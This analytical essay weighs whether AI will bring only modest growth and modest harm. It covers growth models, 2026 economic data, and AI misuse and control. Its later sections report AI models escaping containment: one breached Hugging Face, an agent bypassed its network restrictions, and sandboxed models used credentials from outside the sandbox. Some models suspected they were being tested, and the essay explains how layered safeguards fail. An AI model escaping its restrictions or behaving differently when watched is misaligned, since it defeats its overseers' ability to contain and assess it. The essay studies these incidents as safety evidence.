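Acemoglu's conclusion that AI will add only modestly to growth can hold even if his inputs are far too low. Suppose AI could affect 40% of tasks, companies could profitably automate 60% of those, and automation cut the total cost of the automated tasks by 50%. Productivity would rise by 12% over ten years, or about 1.1% a year. That is 18 times Acemoglu's figure, but it would only raise US growth from about 2% to about 3%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, which is roughly ten times his estimate but would still leave US growth below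 3%.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaves out the most important ones. This is a more serious problem than the paper's choice of inputs. The paper's formula adds up savings on tasks that people already do, so it omits new products and discoveries that AI makes possible. The formula also relies on Hulten's theorem, an approximation for small changes that becomes unreliable if AI makes half the work in an economy nearly free.

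### Weak links

The effect of extensive automation on output depends on how much tasks rely on one another. Tasks are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the others. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold, and better engines wouldn't have saved it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two* (2026) explains how economists turned this idea into a theory of growth in which the hardest part to improve limits the whole.

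Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, and total output is the harmonic mean of their outputs, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/output for each task. If each task starts with an output of 1, total output is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If AI makes the output of one task unlimited, its term in the sum falls to zero and total output becomes 2/(0 + 1) = 2, so output only doubles even though half the economy has become infinitely productive. In general, if a share *s* of equally weighted tasks becomes unlimited and the rest stay the same, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level.

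The harmonic mean is only one possibility. It has an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5, where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that the general formula is (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where *s* is the automated tasks' initial share of GDP. They prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes weak links more restrictive.

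| Share of tasks that becomes unlimited | Output when σ = 0.3 | Output when σ = 0.5 | Average growth when σ = 0.5, if the change takes 30 years | The same, if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 2.3% a year | 7.2% a year |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 8.0% a year | 26% a year |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 17% a year | 58% a year |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

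The formula implies that automating some industries would add little to GDP. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% richer if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited automation of all work that can be done remotely on a computer, which they estimate makes up a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, this would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

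The history of computing is the best evidence that weak links matter. People have access to about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near that much more productive. As Jones (2026) puts it in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, computers calculate at enormous speed, but people still have to decide what to calculate. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, it should now dominate the economy. Instead, its price fell so fast that its share of GDP stayed at a few percent.

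Electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't permanently speed up growth. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, in which case AI might only keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

Still, weak links don't guarantee modest growth. If AI made 90% of tasks unlimited within ten years, growth would average 26% a year with a σ of 0.5, and about 10% a year with a σ of 0.3. Either rate would refute the modest-impact view's claim about benefit, so the view also depends on automation being slow or stopping well short of 90%. The results also depend heavily on σ, whose value for AI is unknown. If σ were 0.75, making half of all tasks unlimited would multiply output by eight.

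The formula also assumes that the output of the remaining tasks stays fixed. In the two-task economy, if workers moved from the automated task to the other one and doubled its output, total output would rise to 2/(0 + 1/2) = 4, not 2. With 90% of tasks automated, each remaining task could have ten times as many workers, and output could rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. In practice, many programmers would not be good electricians, and retraining would take years. But over several decades, the formula probably understates how much automation can raise output.

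### When growth would explode

In an ordinary economy, companies can build more machines but not more workers, so there are fewer workers per machine and each additional machine adds less output. This limit would disappear if machines could do every task, including building other machines. Output would then be proportional to the number and quality of the machines.

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If output were proportional to capital, both would grow by 20%/2.5 − 5% = 3% a year. That isn't explosive, but AI would also do the research that improves the machines. If this research led a given stock of machines to produce 4.4 times as much, growth would reach 30% a year, and every further improvement would raise it again.

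Jones and Tonetti credit 2019 work by Aghion, Jones and Jones with showing that bottlenecks may restrain growth, but also that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti list 2025 work by Epoch AI among later studies that take explosive growth seriously.

The two sides therefore agree on much of the mathematics but disagree about whether some essential tasks will resist automation, and for how long. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) similarly traces the dispute largely to economists' belief that such bottlenecks are a serious constraint.

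Jones and Tonetti simulate the transition instead of assuming that it happens all at once. In their simulations, automation helps people find new ideas, those ideas make further tasks cheap enough to automate, and workers can move to the tasks that remain. In the slow version, AI keeps machines' productivity at the tasks they do growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, the same gap as in US business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

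In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth in income per person exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As in the simple model of AI research, infinity means that the model omits some limit. In May 2026, Jones presented updated results in which growth in the fast version reaches 13% by 2040. Jones concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly".

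Both versions include weak links, but only the slow one supports the modest-impact view. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect something in between. Jones also thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Even the slow version is close to explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation in one number, and growth explodes if that number is above 1. It is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. At 0.95, if the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but so slowly that the rise hardly matters this century.

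These numbers deserve some skepticism. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when companies had automated them, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in US business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also chose the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year, by introspection.

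Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's thinking sensible but expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post also questions Jones's model for assuming a fixed list of tasks with a long tail that is hard to automate. In the model, an invention can provide a better way to till the soil but can't make tilling unnecessary. If companies can redesign products and services to avoid the work that AI does badly, the weak links will matter less.

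Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These tasks will plausibly resist automation, but a shortage of people to do them wouldn't always limit other production. For example, a shortage of kindergarten teachers wouldn't stop a robot factory from making more robots.

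Work that only people can do could hold down measured growth even if automation is extensive. As automated goods become almost free, people spend more of their income on this work, and GDP growth falls towards the rate at which its productivity improves. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. GDP could therefore grow modestly while factories produced enormous quantities of goods, which most people would consider a large benefit. GDP also measures improvements in health poorly, and Conversable Economist suggests that AI's effect on health may matter more than its effect on growth.

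Even if AI and robots could do every human task, they couldn't create more land or natural resources. Those limits might eventually end explosive growth, but they don't establish that growth would level off near today's rates. The modest-impact view depends on bottlenecks that slow growth soon. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, which would create such bottlenecks.

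### Growth in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government had first estimated 3.4%, and it raised the figure partly because companies had invested more in AI and software than it first reported. But growth had been 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and a little over 2% in each of the next two quarters, so the economy grew by only about 2.2% over the four quarters. In May, Thompson described US growth as average, and over the full year it still was.

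Much of AI's contribution to GDP so far has come from building it. Building a data center adds to GDP even if the AI it houses never proves useful. According to the first estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and investment in software rose at 9.6%.

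Many of the chips and servers used for AI come from abroad, so economists have to subtract imports to find how much AI investment adds to US output. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports estimates by three Federal Reserve economists. In the last quarter of 2025, AI investment added about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after subtracting imports, about a third of that quarter's growth.

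Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, also arrives at about a third for 2026. Without subtracting imports, the figure would be 44% for the second quarter. Estimates for 2025 varied even more widely, and Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026) cites two of them. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of that year to investment in information processing equipment and software, while Goldman Sachs's chief economist put AI investment's contribution for the year at "basically zero". They used different definitions and periods, and a percentage share can look large when total growth is small. Epoch AI tries to exclude ordinary office computers by attributing to AI only computer spending above its 2015–2022 trend.

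AI has also raised spending through the stock market. Knightley estimates that people with larger investments have spent about $500 billion more since ChatGPT appeared, which currently adds about 0.4% to GDP. This assumes, generously, that AI accounts for essentially all of the rise in household financial wealth. That extra spending rests on investors' hopes for AI. Consumers still spend very little on AI directly, since only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools.

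### Productivity in 2026

The benefits of using AI at work should appear in productivity. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The 3.6% figure is a first estimate, made before the government raised its GDP figure, so the next estimate will probably be higher.

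That is a real improvement, but it began about three years before ChatGPT appeared. Productivity growth doesn't seem to have accelerated much as AI spread, either. Productivity rose 2.1% over the latest year, almost the same as the average since 2019 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). Even if AI had caused the entire rise from 1.5% to 2.2%, its effect would be modest compared with growth of 10% or 30% a year.

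It is harder to tell how much of the improvement AI caused. In October 2025, Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* reported a Goldman Sachs analysis that found the pickup concentrated in technology and related industries, where AI is especially useful. Goldman Sachs thought it was probably too early to give AI all the credit. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, the Federal Reserve study behind the investment estimates, note that adoption and investment usually come before measurable gains in productivity. Low gains so far are therefore to be expected if the diffusion version is right, but also if a much faster rise is coming soon.

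Labor's share of economic output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation would eventually reduce this share to zero. But the share was declining long before generative AI, so the new low is only weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

### What economists expect

Economists recently underestimated U.S. growth, expecting about 3% for the third quarter when the revised figure was 4.3%. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics says the firm expects growth to stay above the consensus forecast in 2027, but to depend increasingly on an investment boom driven by AI, defense and companies' restocking.

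A boom in data center investment can't keep raising growth unless investment keeps rising. If companies spent a trillion dollars on data centers every year, that spending would add to the level of GDP but not to its growth rate. Continued growth would have to come from what people do with the data centers.

Conversable Economist expects AI's effect on growth to be modest for the next ten or twenty years, as Acemoglu and Cowen do. Bayesian Investor's forecast of at least 30% by 2040 is very different, and the data so far don't rule it out. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation should be easier to check. It starts in 2020 with income per person growing 4.2% a year, already much faster than actual growth, and has it growing more than 6% a year by 2030. If growth is still near 2% then, the economy will have been much closer to their slow version up to that point.

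## Human control and defense as limits on harm

An economy can grow slowly and still suffer a disaster. The modest-impact view therefore needs separate reasons to think AI won't cause a catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Their main reason is that people can limit AI's power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. But even a very capable system can't do much harm without money, access to other systems or authority over people. Unlike the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in restricting power than in alignment.

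Most of the methods they recommend come from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what it needs for its task. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. If a company lets an AI agent pay its bills, for example, it could restrict the agent to known suppliers and $10,000 a day. The agent then wouldn't put the whole company at risk, whether it was brilliant or badly confused. This works only if the agent can't change the limit or persuade someone to raise it.

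Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, continuous monitoring, and designs that let people reverse what an AI has done. They don't want a person to have to approve every action, since they expect that people would soon approve everything without looking, or that the company using the AI would lose business to a less careful rival.

### Accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor place the main responsibility for preventing accidents on the companies that develop and use AI. If a company's product keeps failing, customers leave and injured people sue, and regulators can step in where those pressures are too weak. Companies also tend to try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones, so a robot that shoplifts when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would never be put in charge of a factory.

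Liability works badly, however, when an accident could cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it has. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the risk, even though doing so would save others far more.

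As a partial solution, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* proposes that when AI causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the court could add punitive damages if the precautions that would have prevented the harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. An acknowledged weakness is that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the large ones.

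Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a very large company might "take down civilization with it", and its bankruptcy would then do little to make up for the harm. They give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys people's data. They propose preventing such concentration of power, but that would require deliberate action, and only a few companies currently make the most capable models.

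### Arms races

In an arms race, competitors neglect safety because they fear losing to others who do. This has happened in mining, meatpacking, steamboats and aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end once regulators make companies pay for the harm they cause, and they see self-driving cars as a recent success. Waymo, which is reportedly cautious, leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively and fell behind after regulators revoked its license, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

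They also describe how regulators have failed to keep up as social media companies compete to build ever more engaging recommendation algorithms. It is usually clear when a car has hit someone, but researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do. Regulation therefore works well against harms that are visible and easy to trace, but much less well against harms that build up unnoticed.

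Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a race between countries, because a country that uses unsafe AI mostly hurts itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. The comparison fails for accidents that cross borders, such as the spread of an engineered disease or of an AI system that copies itself onto foreign computers.

The bigger gap is military AI, which "AI as Normal Technology" explicitly leaves out of its analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Armed forces have the most destructive weapons and some of the strongest reasons to rush AI into use, so a forecast that excludes them can't support much confidence that AI won't cause mass death.

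### Misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI models to recognize and refuse every harmful request. A marketer and a fraudster may ask for the same persuasive email, so the model writing it can't distinguish between them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on later defenses, such as spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and training for employees.

They seem to be right that refusals are unreliable. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Criminals were already using AI by then. One used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data and set ransom demands, and another with little technical skill used Claude to build ransomware and sell it. These crimes are serious,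 but similar in kind and scale to earlier ones.

The later defenses against biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. An attacker also needs equipment and practical skill that a chatbot can't fully supply. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will also work against terrorists who use AI.

A defense may work equally well against each attempt and still not be enough. If defenses stop 99% of attempts, and AI raises the number of serious attempts from one to 100 a decade, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one every thousand years to one every ten years. Missing 1% of fraudulent emails is excellent for a filter, but people could not tolerate the same failure rate in defenses against pandemics.

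### Misalignment

Misaligned AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions without anyone meaning harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these risks. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor think research might likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero.

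The AI Futures Project team argues against dismissing such risks as speculative. Uncertainty about whether a risk is real doesn't make it small. If there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, and dangerous AI would cause a catastrophe half the time, the overall risk is 5%. Astronomers could learn years ahead whether an asteroid would hit Earth in 2032, but nobody can promise that alignment research will finish before companies build advanced AI.

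Narayanan and Kapoor's main safeguard is that an AI must first prove itself on unimportant tasks. This should catch an AI that misunderstands instructions, but it may not catch one that understands what its testers want and behaves differently once it has more power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by improving tests, using AI to detect deception, and examining models' internals. Whether control is enough without alignment therefore depends largely on whether detection improves as quickly as AI's ability to evade it.

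### When finding flaws helps the defender

The offense-defense balance is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. For example, both sides can use software that finds security flaws.

If a company runs such a tool on a program before releasing it and repairs every flaw the tool finds, attackers who later run the same tool will find nothing, so only the defender gains. The company also has better access to its own program than outsiders do. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, which automatically test a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and anyone can download them, yet they have mainly strengthened defense.

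The advantage can reverse once people are using the program, because somebody has to write a fix and every hospital and school that uses the program has to install it. In this invented example, installation takes 60 days with or without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The defender finds the flaw | Day 30 | Day 1 |
| All users have installed the repair | Day 90 | Day 61 |
| An attacker can exploit the flaw | Day 100 | Day 3 |
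| Users are exposed for | 0 days | 58 days |

AI speeds up both the attacker and the defender. The defender finishes the repair a month sooner, but users are much worse off because installation is now the slowest step.

Signs of this problem have already appeared. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says that language models find so many bugs that people struggle to check and repair them all. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that advances in automated flaw-finding tend to favor defenders. By May 2026, they still expected well-equipped defenders to benefit, but said that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as the early internet did when teenagers could bring down major websites. They expected schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

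### Resilience or restricted access

People who worry about misuse often want to limit who can obtain powerful AI, a policy called nonproliferation. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience instead. They would pay people to report flaws in more kinds of software, help hospitals and utilities test their own systems with AI, and improve the screening of DNA orders. These measures would help whether or not an attack involved AI.

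Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear weapons to show how much effort restriction takes. Keeping the weapons from spreading has required a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These restrictions have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The basic techniques for building AI, however, are widely known, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months, governments that want a longer delay would have to keep tightening them, perhaps by licensing every new model and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

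They also think that a country that relies on restriction may neglect its other defenses and be unprepared when a model leaks or training becomes cheaper. Poor security at the AI companies strengthens this argument. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. They can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. A stolen model would be ready to use, unlike stolen uranium, which would still have to be made into a bomb.

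Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every restriction. They think testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. The practical dispute is therefore partly about how much a delay of a few months would help defenders. It could help a great deal if, for example, a hospital needs two months to install a patch.

The main objection to relying on resilience is that some harms leave no time to adapt. A company can restore its files from a backup after an attack, but nobody can bring back the people who die in a pandemic before a vaccine is ready. This is an objection to relying on society's record of learning from disasters, since the first disaster might be too large, but not to Narayanan and Kapoor's policy itself, which includes preparing in advance. Preparation also requires competent governments, and they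 describe the US record on resilience as underwhelming.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

AI's discoveries in cryptography show that defenses against the same capability can differ greatly. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US government was considering as a standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000, working with one researcher who wasn't an expert in that kind of cryptography. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

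Containment worked almost perfectly here. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so nobody had to install a repair. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June, and they confirmed it and withdrew the scheme on July 29 (The Hacker News, 2026). The review process was meant to find such weaknesses before they could cause harm, and AI made it more thorough.

A second result, published at the same time, concerned a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Claude found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, which is less reassuring about people's ability to keep up with AI.

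The findings made public in December were more serious because they concerned cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also decided to replace their own vulnerable systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

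The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a separate statement with two other agencies, it said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The statements are compatible, since a weakness can be dangerous before anyone can exploit it widely. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies expect criminals and hostile states to gain such capabilities eventually.

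Cryptographers had already developed new standards to protect against future quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect those standards. Preparation for one threat therefore provided a defense against another, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor would hope for.

The difficulty is installing the new standards everywhere. Organizations first have to find where they use the old cryptography. Some hardware may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Before these findings, officials in the United States and Britain were aiming to finish by the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. If a hostile state found the same weaknesses by the end of 2027, an organization that met that deadline exactly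 could be exposed for three years.

Some of the damage would also be irreversible. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. A bank can change its encryption, but it can't protect copies that were already stolen.

Restricting access to the findings complemented resilience, at least for a while, because it protected people while they upgraded their defenses. Zvi, a frequent critic of the normal-technology view, argues that unforeseen capabilities could do much more harm if American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead. It is uncertain how long such a lead lasts. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, but the companies appeared to be continuing.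 They argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Failures inside OpenAI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of AI's effects, good and bad, to come from deployment. Yet several of the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved models that OpenAI had not released. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on the failures. This is the gradual process Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a small trial exposes problems before a wider release.

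In another incident, an unreleased model gained access to external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Containment failed, and the model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. But Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in its defense, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defenders benefit when capable AI is widely available.

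OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the breach and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. New monitoring tools were supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), if staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the run immediately.

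On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got past its network restrictions during a training run and asked a public chatbot for help with a search task. In its safety case, an evidence-based argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped the run, paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and abandoned the model involved. The training process had correctly penalized the behavior, but the penalty evidently wasn't enough to prevent it.

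The monitoring produced an alert, but the automatic stop didn't work. Staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. That was five times as long as the August procedure allowed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the pause ended on October 1 and that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds start only when the order is given, and the September delay came before the order.

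The incident did no known damage, and people stopped it. It also shows why several safeguards together may protect less than they seem to. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a model that gets past the first may be unusually good at getting past the others. If the second and third each fail half the time when the first has failed, all three fail together one time in 40. In September, the network restrictions and the automatic stop both failed in the same run, and the remaining protection was a person reading an alert.

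OpenAI's willingness to stop is evidence that companies will sometimes accept expense and delay for the sake of safety before a law requires it. But OpenAI said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays", which is a reason to doubt that companies will keep doing this voluntarily if competitors don't.

### Unsafe behavior in tests

Tests by AI companies and governments provide more systematic evidence. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) and measured how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop suggests that developers can quickly reduce unsafe behavior once they can measure it, as one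 would expect if misalignment were an ordinary engineering problem.

But the newer model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. In a British government test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). So some of the improvement might reflect how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Reading a model's written reasoning is of limited help because it doesn't always reveal the model's real motivations, as Fortune notes. This is a problem for any plan to give AI more authority as it passes more tests.

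Companies run so many agents that even a failure rate far below the 3.1% found in a weakened sandbox would leave many unsafe attempts to catch every day. An engineer would ordinarily find the 3.1% rate encouraging, because the real sandbox should be stronger.

### Why the lack of a catastrophe proves little

AI had not caused a catastrophe by December 2026, four years after ChatGPT appeared. The modest-impact view predicts this, but most of its critics would have predicted it too. Someone who thought AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of those years would have seen a 96% chance of getting through all four without one. Many critics would put the early risk much lower, because they expect the danger to come from systems more capable than any built so far.

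Four years is also a very short record. If the risk were the same every year, it would have to be above about 53% a year for four safe years to be surprising at the usual 5% level. Nobody in this debate thinks the risk has been anywhere near that high, so the record can't distinguish between their views.

A longer record would still be hard to interpret. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because they have millions of similar cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI catastrophes have no such reference class. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people can't even list all the relevant events, let alone assign probabilities to them. These problems undermine both precise estimates of doom and confident claims that the risk is negligible.

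The near misses of 2026 don't show that catastrophe is close, either. In September, an agent broke its restrictions to get help with a search task, which is very different from seeking power over people. The incident is better evidence about how well the safeguards work, since they failed only weeks after OpenAI had strengthened them.

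## Whether limits on benefit are also limits on harm

People often expect AI to be fairly harmless for the same reason that they expect it to be fairly unimportant. A technology that is too weak or too little used to transform an economy seems unlikely to wreck one. This reasoning is easier to check as an argument with three premises:

1. Over the next few decades, AI won't become extremely capable, or society will take it up slowly.
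2. A transformative benefit requires AI that is both extremely capable and in wide use.
3. A catastrophe requires both of these too.

If all three premises are true, AI will bring neither a transformative benefit nor a catastrophe in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor don't set out their case this way, but they come close to the premise about catastrophe in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they describe both benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development".

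The conclusion about danger depends on that premise. Someone who rejected it and accepted the other two could still forecast slow growth, but would have no reason yet to feel safe.

In the capability version of the modest-impact view, the premise is fairly plausible. If AI systems stay mediocre, there are few ways they could kill hundreds of millions of people. In the diffusion version, AI may become extremely capable while few organizations have adapted to it. The premise then has to mean that such AI can't cause a catastrophe until it is widely used, which is much harder to defend.

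In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize people who treat ChatGPT's huge audience as proof of rapid adoption. "Deployment is not diffusion", they write, because a company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of users almost at once, but people take much longer to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. This is a good reason to expect slow economic effects. But even 0.5% of several hundred million users is more than a million people, and only a few of them would need bad intentions for harm to follow. Most of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow diffusion, so they would do little to prevent harm that requires only deployment.

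### Harm that doesn't wait for wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a criminal who uses AI to write malicious software doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator's approval. Criminals can also put up with unreliable tools. An airline can't let an AI agent issue refunds if it gets 30% of them wrong, but a fraudster who sends 10,000 messages loses almost nothing when 3,000 of them make no sense. Unreliability therefore delays many good uses of AI more than it delays this kind of harm. It is a bigger obstacle to an attack that someone can try only once, or that could poison the attacker.

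Harm can also begin inside a lab. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached another company. If internal testing counts as deployment, it is still true that risks arise from deployment. But this kind of deployment can begin the day a model finishes training, without involving customers, courts or most regulators, so society doesn't get decades to adapt.

A few powerful organizations could adopt AI quickly while everyone else is slow. The AI Futures Project team bases most of its case for AI's importance on its use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The team notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. If a military command of 5,000 people handed its planning to AI, the share of American workers using AI would rise by about 0.003 percentage points. No survey would detect the change, but it could matter more than a million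 office workers using chatbots.

Finance provides a milder example. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, and that new safeguards followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading. As they argue, this is evidence that regulators can respond to dangerous new uses, but the regulators responded after the crash, and they had the chance because the markets recovered. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that very rapid adoption could leave regulators unable to intervene in time. They wrote in 2025 that they had seen no such adoption in consequential tasks, though their analysis leaves out military AI.

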